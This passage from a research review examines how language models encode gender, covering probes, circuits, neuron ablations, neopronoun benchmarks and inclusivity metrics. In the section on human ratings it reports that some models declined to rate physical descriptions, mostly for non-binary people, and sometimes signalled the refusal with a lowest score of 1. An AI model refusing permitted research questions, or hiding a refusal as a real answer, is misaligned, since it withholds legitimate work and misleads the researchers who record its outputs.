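On this measure, the average score for "nurse" falls among those of words that are female by definition, and "carpenter" scores the same as "prince". But the models differ widely. In BERT-large, "nurse" scored only +0.57, below all 13 female group terms tested. The female side also looks less evenly graded than a ranking would suggest, because there is a wide gap between "receptionist" and the next occupation, "hairdresser".

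Limisiewicz and Mareček then trained a probe to rotate the hidden states into new coordinates and find which ones carried stereotypes and which carried the gender of a pronoun. They coded "they" as zero, halfway between "she" and "he". Some coordinates carried both. Removing the stereotype coordinates from BERT-base's last layer cut the average squared score by 73 percent for gender-neutral nouns, but also by 53 percent for gendered ones. When they kept the coordinates that mattered more for pronouns, the reductions were 63 and 39 percent, so gendered nouns were less affected but more stereotype remained.

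*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) found a similar overlap in Llama 2 13B. Definitional gender, which is part of a word's meaning, was concentrated in a few strong dimensions, while stereotypes were spread over many weak ones. The debiasing method kept 12 to 22 dimensions in each edited layer to protect definitional gender. Measured by covariance, it removed about 99 percent of the stereotype signal but also 54 to 69 percent of the definitional signal. In the model's output, the influence of stereotypes on pronouns fell by about half, and the influence of definitional gender fell by about a third.

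Veloso and Schütze (2026) provide more direct evidence in *GKnow*, where they looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. A circuit is a small part of a model's internal connections that can reproduce most of its behaviour on a task. For each type of prompt, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't" or "The sister is nice, isn't", they found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80 percent of the behaviour. They then tested each circuit on the other tasks.

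The circuits were largely interchangeable. In Llama, a circuit identified while the model named the gender of stereotyped words fully reproduced the model's behaviour when it named a gender from a pronoun. In OLMo-7B, one neuron contributed to pronoun choice after both kinds of noun. One end of this neuron's range is linked to "spokesman" and "handsome", and the other to "she", "her" and "woman".

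Veloso and Schütze also switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in Llama. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word.

| Prompts | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype, before | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
| Stereotype, after | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Gender by definition, before | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
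| Gender by definition, after | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

The stereotyped answer lost 20.7 percentage points, which looks like successful debiasing. Most of that probability went to neutral words, though, and the ratio of expected to opposite gender fell only from 2.3 to 2.0. For words with a gender by definition, the same ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. Neurons chosen for their role in stereotypes therefore mattered more for telling women from men where the text gave a correct answer. (*GKnow* is about the side effects of such edits; *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) masks neurons while models rewrite sentences in gendered or neutral language.)

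Some of this overlap may come from the last steps of choosing a word. The connections that produce "she" after "nurse" and after "sister" could be the same even if the model represents the two nouns differently. Comparing these circuits with ones that choose between words unrelated to gender would help show how much of the overlap is specific to gender.

The shared mechanism partly justifies placing "nurse" and "woman" on the same axis. Both words seem to push the output toward "she" through many of the same parts of the model, so their positions can be compared by how strongly they push. But the axis does not show whether the push comes from a word's meaning or from a stereotype, so a score of +1.8 could belong to "maid" or to "nurse". Moving "nurse" toward zero along a shared axis is also likely to weaken the link between "woman" and "she", unless the method protects group terms separately,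 as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with static vectors.

### Female features and the male default

Interventions often affect female words more than male ones. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested whether their models could fill in a hidden pronoun for a person whose gender was usually clear from the name. Before any change, ELECTRA was right for 68.0 percent of male pronouns and 62.4 percent of female ones. After the researchers removed the stereotype coordinates from its last layer, the model had less information about gender and mostly defaulted to "he", so accuracy rose to 73.1 percent for male pronouns and fell to 28.0 percent for female ones.

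A small informal test of Google's Gemma-2-2B, published online as *Micro-experiment*, supports the same conclusion. It compares how the model continues "John was a young" and "Mary was a young", using a tool that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to the next word. Gender features supplied 73.8 percent of the measured contribution to "woman" but only 28.8 percent of that to "man". Steering the female features by −0.1 changed the output from "woman" to "man", but steering the male features by −0.5 or even −1.0 did not produce a female word.

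This exploratory experiment used only two names and one sentence pattern, and its author was unsure that the percentages were the best measure. If −0.1 is a multiplier on the features' original strength, it slightly reverses the features, which is a much bigger change than a reader might expect from the number. The author also reports only the top word, not how its probability changed.

Other kinds of models also show signs of a masculine default. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found that an LSTM had this default built into its weights and used the gender information in word vectors mainly for feminine phrases. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) hid the 5 percent of a speech translation system's input most relevant to a feminine translation, and over 70 percent of the terms that could still be scored became masculine. If masculine is the default, hiding more of the input could never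 produce a feminine form.

One possible reading is that the model produces "woman" only when there is a female signal, and "man" otherwise. A word at the male end of a probe's scale might then either be male or carry no gender information, as with the gender unit in *The Birth of Bias*.

A shifted zero point could produce much of the same pattern, however. In Limisiewicz and Mareček's tests, the 13 female group terms had an average score of +1.99 and the 13 male ones an average of −0.80. Suppose that the two sets are equally far from an even split between "she" and "he", but the model already leans male when the noun is hidden. If the lean is $m$ and the distance is $L$:

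$$L+m=1.99,\qquad L-m=0.80$$

This gives a distance of about 1.40 and a lean of about 0.60. For the poles to be symmetrical even though the scores are not, the model would need to give "he" about 64 percent of the two pronouns' combined probability before the noun appears, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

Male-associated nouns also carry a gender signal of their own. "King" and "carpenter" made male pronouns more likely than they were by default, when the noun was hidden. In the three Llama models that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested, "he" was only 8 to 10 percentage points more likely than "she" for nouns rated neutral. *The Birth of Bias* found a strong asymmetry in the input vectors but not in the behaviour it tested.

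Gender in these models may be best described as an axis with two ends, where the zero point favours men and the male signal is weaker or more scattered than the female one. Klein and colleagues also found that male information was more spread out in their Dutch BERT. If so, −0.5 and +0.5 are not equal and opposite associations, and a probe that treats them that way will misjudge words near the middle. Measuring a female and a male feature separately, then steering each by the same amount from a neutral sentence, would show how unequal they are. The comparison should use changes in log odds, not just the most likely word.

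### Steering through a middle that the model may never use

A feature built from two poles can be steered continuously even if the model never uses the values in between. Suppose that a model chooses a pronoun with this rule, where $z$ is its internal gender value:

$$P(\text{she})=\sigma(3z)$$

Suppose also that ordinary text only produces $z$ values of −1 and +1. "Nurse" would always give +1 and a probability of about 0.95 for "she", while "carpenter" would always give −1 and a probability of about 0.05. A researcher could still set $z$ to 0.3 and get a probability of 0.71, or change it in tiny steps and draw a smooth curve. The curve would show how the formula responds to values between −1 and +1, but no occupation word would produce those values.

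A steep curve would not prove that the feature is binary. With 30 instead of 3 in the formula, the output would switch abruptly near zero, but the internal values of "librarian" and "nurse" could still differ by degree.

Steering experiments therefore need to be combined with measurements of naturally occurring values. Researchers could record $z$ for many occupation words in sentences with no other clue to gender, then give "librarian" the value that the model computed for "nurse", and vice versa. If the probability of "she" after each word moved to roughly the other word's level, including for pairs within the female-leaning half, the model would be using graded values that it computes itself. The mirror image in Qwen-1.8B comes closest to this test, because Cyberey and colleagues scaled each sentence's own value instead of replacing it with one they chose.

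## Tests with neutral and non-binary terms

A single gender axis can rank "nurse", "librarian" and "carpenter", but a score in the middle is hard to interpret. Genders other than female and male also have no position of their own on the axis.

### Four meanings of a midpoint

A word can score near zero because it carries no gender information ("windscreen"), because it is linked equally to women and men, or because it describes a non-binary identity ("genderqueer"). It can also be neutral by design, such as singular "they" or "firefighter", a replacement for "fireman".

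Separate female and male scores, like those Sutton and colleagues calculated for jobs, distinguish "windscreen" from a word strongly associated with both genders. In this invented example, each association ranges from 0 to 1.

| Word | Female association | Male association | Female minus male |
|---|---|---|---|
| windscreen | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| teenager | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| nurse | 0.75 | 0.45 | +0.30 |

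On a single line, "windscreen" and "teenager" get the same score. With two numbers, they are far apart.

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* gives cosine similarities from GloVe vectors trained on English Wikipedia. "Doctor" has a similarity of 0.791 to "woman" and 0.809 to "man", so the difference is almost zero. "Nurse" is less similar to "woman" (0.746) than "doctor" is, and it counts as the more female job only because it is much further from "man".

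Separate male and female scores still don't show whether a word is neutral by definition or non-binary. "Firefighter" is neutral by definition but may lean strongly male by association, so a neutral word need not score near the midpoint. A word like "genderqueer" could score low for both genders if a model has learned little about it, which wouldn't distinguish it from "windscreen". If the model has learned that it describes people, it could score high for both, as "teenager" might.

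### Adding non-binary words to the axis

One possible remedy is to build the gender direction from a wider set of words. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* tests this with three lists: 12 female and male words such as "she" and "boy", 12 pronoun forms such as "they", "xe" and "zir", and both lists combined. It runs a principal component analysis on each. If the combined list captured gender in general, its direction should be close to those from the other two.

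They measured closeness by cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). The combined direction was 1.48 from the female/male direction and 1.93 from the non-binary one, so they concluded that an axis built from all the words would mostly represent the two conventional genders.

The numbers may support the opposite conclusion. A distance above 1 means a negative cosine, so the two cosines are −0.48 and −0.93. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If each list produced a single component, we can reverse the combined one, and the distances become 0.52 and 0.07. The combined direction would then be almost the same as the non-binary one.

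Even so, the researchers warn that this direction would probably reflect how often the words occur rather than non-binary gender. Their copy of Wikipedia contained "he" more than 15 million times, "they" 4.9 million times and "xe" about 4,500 times. Most occurrences of "xe" referred to an organisation called Xe, and "ze" was mostly a Polish word. The non-binary list includes both common words such as "they" and "them" and very rare ones such as "zem", so the greatest variation within it may simply be in word frequency. Pairs like she/he reduce this problem because both words are common, but "xe" has no obvious partner.

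The same researchers also tested BERT with a sentence pattern that links a pronoun to a job. The table shows the average probability of each pronoun.

| Pronoun | Stereotypically male jobs | Stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| he | 0.578 | 0.179 |
| she | 0.156 | 0.417 |
| they | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| xe | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The probabilities of "he" and "she" depend heavily on the type of job. The probability of "they" hardly varies, and "xe" is extremely unlikely for any job. A score that compares only "she" with "he" would leave out "they" and "xe".

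### Gender terms and sex characteristics

Hafner and colleagues studied how models represent gender itself, apart from stereotypes about jobs. They tested 16 pretrained models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, with between 60 million and 71 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their prompts used ten sex characteristics, five conventionally male and five conventionally female, in phrases such as "The person who has testosterone is". They then measured the probability of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

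For every prompt and model, the most likely of the seven terms was "a man" or "a woman". For the largest Llama model and Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models, that term matched the sex conventionally associated with the occupation in all ten cases.

Most people are women or men, so a model could recognise a term for another gender and still give it a low probability. Hafner and colleagues therefore added a baseline of 47 random nouns of similar length, such as "courthouse", none of which can describe a person. In the largest T5 model, all five of the other gender terms were consistently less likely than the median noun. In Mixtral, the same was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Hafner and colleagues describe this as erasure.

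The baseline has a weakness, because the nouns were matched for length but not for frequency. "Courthouse" is probably much more common in the training text than "genderqueer", which would raise the probability of "courthouse". Even so, a model that had learned that "genderqueer" describes people should assign it a higher probability than "courthouse" in a sentence about a person. "Transgender" is also a different kind of term from "genderqueer", since many transgender people are women or men.

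To compare models of different sizes, Hafner and colleagues combined the results into one score. In effect, it compares the conventional term $g_s$ for each sex characteristic $s$ with the six other terms:

$$F=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{s}\sum_{g\neq g_s}\Big[\log P(g_s\mid s)-\log P(g\mid s)\Big]$$

This account of the score is a reconstruction. The formula in the paper adds one log-probability and subtracts six for each characteristic, which would give almost any model a large positive score, but the reported values are small, ranging from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral. Their rank correlation with model size is 0.89.

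Hafner and colleagues conclude that larger models associate gender more strongly with sex. However, 50 of the 60 comparisons pair "a man" or "a woman" with one of the five rarer terms, so a model could get a high score by preferring common phrases, regardless of the sex characteristic.

Their second test avoids this problem by comparing the same term's probability in two contexts, such as "a man" after "testosterone" and after "estrogen". The rarity of the term affects both probabilities, so it largely cancels out. "A man" was usually more likely after male characteristics and "a woman" after female ones, and the pattern was more consistent in larger models. This result is better evidence for their conclusion than the combined score. The five other terms were slightly more likely after female characteristics in many of the smaller models and had no consistent direction in the larger ones,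 so they did not have a stable position in the middle either.

Hafner and colleagues also measured links to illness. They used prompts such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with 40 mental and 70 physical illnesses, and compared each illness's probability with its probability for "a man". All five terms shifted the models toward mental illness relative to physical illness. "A woman" did so in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. Body dysmorphia ranked among a term's three most strongly linked illnesses eight times, and panic disorder and anorexia were also frequent.

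Psychiatric manuals long classified gender variance as a disorder, which may be one source of this association. A bias test that included only women and men could not detect it.

These results are compatible with graded associations between occupations and gender. In BERT, "she" accounts for 21 percent of the combined probability of "she" and "he" for stereotypically male jobs and 70 percent for stereotypically female ones. Individual jobs could be spread across the range between these figures without "xe" being any more likely.

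### Neopronouns and misgendering

Misgendering tests check whether a model uses the right pronoun after the text has supplied it. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* tested BERT on sentences about a person going to "their" or "xir" appointment, each followed by a sentence with the pronoun missing. BERT filled the gap correctly 86 percent of the time for "he", 79 percent for "she" and 52 percent for "they". It was never correct for "xe" and "ze", but its vocabulary doesn't contain them as whole words, so it was almost bound to fail a test with a single gap.

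The MISGENDERED benchmark of 2023 states the pronouns outright, for example "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and then leaves a gap in a sentence about the same person. It covers five grammatical forms with ten sentence patterns each. *Do They Understand Them?* quotes the original results, which came from older models without example answers in the prompt:

| Pronouns | Accuracy |
|---|---|
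| he, she | 75.9% |
| singular they | 31.0% |
| neopronouns | 7.6% |

With a few examples in the prompt, accuracy on neopronouns rose to between 45 and 65 percent, so much of the original failure occurred even though the models could produce the words.

The 2025 update, *Do They Understand Them?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. It reports clear improvements, especially for "he", "she" and "they", but inconsistent accuracy for neopronouns. All five models are now more than a year old, so their remaining errors are weak evidence about current models.

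The update also reverses the task. A model reads a passage such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and classifies Alex as male, female or non-binary. Some names conflict with the pronoun, which tests whether the model relies on the name instead of the pronoun.

A model could score 82 percent on this task by always answering "non-binary", because 16,200 of the 19,800 items use neopronouns. The answer key also wrongly assumes that a pronoun determines a person's gender. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* reports a small survey of 19 non-binary people, in which 84 percent used "they", 26 percent used "she", 16 percent used "he" and nearly a third used more than one set. Guessing someone's gender from their pronouns is therefore not a well-defined task, although respecting their pronouns is.

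Shrestha and colleagues extended their mixed-effects regression, which allows for differences between sentence patterns, to five neopronouns. They measured how much more a personality or character word raised the probability of male or female person words than the probability of neopronouns. Across seven BERT-type models, most of the gaps were small or negligible by their measure of effect size.

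The ALBERT models were the exception. ALBERT-base would have appeared unbiased in a test with only two gender categories, but its gaps between male words and neopronouns ranged from 7.40 to 8.52 across nine traits. If the logarithms are natural, revealing the trait favoured male words over neopronouns by a factor of about 1,600 to 5,000.

Those factors should be treated with caution, though. Gender category explained only a small to medium share of the variation in the scores, so individual scores must have varied enormously, as we would expect when the calculation divides by the tiny probability of a rare word. The comparison also sets five neopronouns against 94 pairs of gendered words, mostly nouns such as "father". In a further test of Llama-3.1-8B, Shrestha and colleagues found no significant gap between women and men but medium to large gaps for neopronouns on every trait. These tests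 used traits, so they don't show how models link neopronouns to jobs.

### Neurons for neutral wording

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (May 2026) adds a neutral category to the study of a model's internal workings. The researchers looked for feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, where a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer's MLP computes. They assigned a neuron to a category if it was clearly more active for that category's sentences than for the other categories' sentences.

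They then had each model rewrite sentences in a target form with the neurons for the other two categories switched off. If the neurons control wording, the share of words in the target form should rise. The table shows the change in this share, in percentage points, on two datasets, compared with rewriting with no neurons switched off.

| Target form | Qwen, InclusiveGender | Qwen, GCGender | Llama, InclusiveGender | Llama, GCGender |
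|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.89 | +0.10 |
| Masculine | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.33 | +0.76 |
| Neutral | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.31 | 0.00 |

The neutral neurons increased neutral wording in only one of the four tests, and by only 0.22 points, or about one extra neutral word in every 460 words. The smaller effects also depend on how the researchers selected the neurons. On the GCGender data, a slightly stricter activation threshold changed the effect on feminine wording from +0.07 to −0.10.

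Human judges saw a bigger difference, rating 85 to 87 percent of the ordinary rewrites as correct for the target gender and 94 to 99 percent of those produced with neurons switched off. One of the two judges also found that switching neurons off changed the meaning more often.

Most of the selected neurons in Qwen were in the first six layers, which suggests that many of them respond to particular words such as "she" or "they". The neutral sentences used "they" for people with job titles such as "advertising executive", but a person referred to this way need not be non-binary. The results therefore concern neutral wording rather than non-binary identity, even though one of the prompts used to create the data equates the two by requesting sentences that are "gender-neutral and non-binary".

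### An index of eleven pronoun sets

Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, combined seven measures into one score for each of 22 models. They used "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns. The measures cover whether a model keeps to the pronouns in a prompt and whether changing them alters the sentiment, toxicity or meaning of its output. They also cover which pronouns the model uses for stereotypes and jobs, and whether it solves mathematics problems equally well with different pronouns.

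Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept to the given pronouns most often, with average accuracies of 0.75 and 0.73, compared with 0.22 for GPT-2. None of the models used a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. When the prompt mentioned only a friend's job, "they" rarely made up more than 10 percent of the pronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72 percent of the time, "he" 26 percent and "they" 2 percent.

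The combined index is harder to interpret. For pronoun accuracy, Shan and colleagues divide the standard deviation across pronoun sets by the mean, and convert the result to a score:

$$\text{GDR}=\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

A model with 10 percent accuracy for every pronoun set has no variation and gets a perfect score of 1. A model with 95 percent accuracy for "he", "she" and "they" and 65 percent for all eight neopronoun sets gets about 0.85, although it is more accurate for every set. The score measures how equal accuracy is across pronouns, so readers also need the accuracies themselves.

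The occupation measure compares the pronouns a model produces for 80 jobs with an equal share for every set. It leaves out "they", because most models use it so often that it would dominate the results. If $O_{mg}$ is the share of pronoun set $g$ for job $m$, and $G$ is the number of sets, the score over $M$ jobs is:

$$\text{OF}=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(O_{mg}-\frac{1}{G}\right)^2$$

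With the ten remaining sets, a model that uses "he" and "she" equally for every job scores 0.60. A model that always uses "she" scores 0.10, and so does a model that uses "she" for every nurse and "he" for every engineer, so the measure does not distinguish a general preference for "she" from a stereotype. A model that uses "they" in 90 percent of cases and "she" in the rest would also score 0.10, so the measure penalises avoiding gendered pronouns too.

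An equal share is also a questionable target, because it would require neopronouns in eight out of ten sentences about a friend whose pronouns are unknown. A more reasonable standard is that a model should not assume a gender when none is given, and should use the right pronouns when they are specified.

### Human ratings for three categories

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected 14,706 ratings of 316 physical descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", from 304 people in the United States. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one of the three, so they could not directly compare women with men on that feature.

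The correlation between the features' ratings for women and their ratings for men was −0.16. It would be close to −1 if female and male were opposite ends of one line. Random noise in the ratings pulls correlations toward zero, but it doesn't explain why the correlation was −0.61 for features that people listed when looking at pictures and +0.27 for features taken from novels. The participants who looked at pictures had to explain why they associated a face with a gender, which probably produced features that set women and men apart.

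With a correlation of −0.16 and equal variances, the difference between the female and male ratings would account for 58 percent of their total variation. The other 42 percent would be in their sum, which a single male-to-female scale leaves out.

The ratings for non-binary people correlated positively with those for both women and men. Features that people considered likely for everyone got high ratings in all three categories, so the ratings for non-binary people were not a midpoint between the other two. Only a few features were rated highest for non-binary people, and participants agreed least about this category.

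Wan and colleagues gave 16 language models the same questions. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models used the ends of the scale less than people did. Some instruction-tuned models and Gemini 3 Flash also declined to answer, mostly when the question was about a non-binary person. In some of these cases they rejected the question by giving the lowest rating, 1, which a researcher who recorded only the number would mistake for a very weak association.

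Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict the average human rating from a sentence such as "a woman has broad shoulders". The model averages the hidden states in the last layer of OLMo-2-7B and applies a linear formula to the result. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.764 with human ratings held out from training.

This graded probe has more than two categories, so it is a useful template for work on occupations. However, the researchers also fine-tuned OLMo-2, so the result doesn't show how much of this information was already in the pretrained hidden states. A linear probe on the unchanged model would test that. It would also need ratings of jobs, because the model may not associate gender with nursing in the same way as it does with jawlines.

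### Rare words, split tokens and unstable estimates

A common objection to including more genders is that there is too little data. According to *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, "she" appears about 9,000 times as often in English text as "nonbinary". A model may therefore have only a vague representation of the word, and a probe trained on such words may detect rarity instead of gender.

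The rarity of these words is a good reason to add controls, but not to leave the words out. If a model has learned little about "nonbinary", that is a result about coverage. Researchers can compare "genderqueer" with equally rare nouns for people. If the model treats those nouns as plausible descriptions of a person but not "genderqueer", rarity alone does not explain the difference. Neopronoun accuracy improves after a few examples, which also suggests that some failures depend more on the prompt than on missing knowledge.

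Tokenisation causes a different problem. Models break rare words into pieces, so "nonbinary" might become "non", "bi" and "nary". The probability of the whole word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

$$P(\text{nonbinary})=P(\text{non})\times P(\text{bi}\mid\text{non})\times P(\text{nary}\mid\text{nonbi})$$

If the probabilities of a word's three pieces are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.0045. The later pieces lower the product relatively little here because they are easy to guess from the first, but they could lower it much more for an unfamiliar word such as "xemself". Comparing the same word in two contexts, as Hafner and colleagues did with their matched prompts, removes most of this effect because the word has the same pieces both times. Tests designed for a single token have to exclude words with several pieces or be changed to allow more tokens.

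The estimates can also be unstable, as the scores for ALBERT suggest. More sentence patterns and a regression like that of Shrestha and colleagues would help, as long as researchers publish the uncertainty for each category. A wide interval around the score for "xe" means the association is unknown, which is different from a reliable score of zero.

A third category can also be misleading. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity* warns against treating all non-binary genders as one group, and questions whether models should represent gender as discrete categories at all. "Agender" usually describes a person without a gender and "genderfluid" a person whose gender changes, so averaging their scores would combine terms with different meanings. Researchers can partly address this by scoring each term separately, but a fixed list of terms will always be incomplete.

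### What a multi-category probe should report

Adding a third label to a standard classifier is not enough. If the probabilities for female, male and non-binary have to add up to one, "windscreen" and "teenager" could both get a third for each. The ambiguity would have moved from the middle of a line to the middle of a triangle. A separate yes-or-no score for each category $k$ avoids this:

$$P_k(h)=\sigma(w_k\cdot h+b_k)$$

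"Windscreen" could then score 0.02 in all three categories and "teenager" 0.60 in all three. To learn the difference, the probe needs training examples unrelated to gender and examples that apply to several genders. Neutral wording should have its own score, because "firefighter" doesn't state a gender and "nonbinary" does.

For each occupation word, researchers should publish all of these scores and their spread across sentences. They should report results for each non-binary term separately, with its frequency and number of tokens, next to results for equally rare control words. If the probe relies on a model's answers, they should count refusals separately.

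Researchers should also say what each score is meant to detect. A model may have no stereotype about which jobs non-binary people do, but still link them to mental illness or fail to use their pronouns. A low score for "nonbinary" and "nurse" would not rule out either problem.

Researchers who use separate scores can still subtract the male score from the female one to get a position between the two poles. They can then compare that position with projections from earlier work and with labour statistics.
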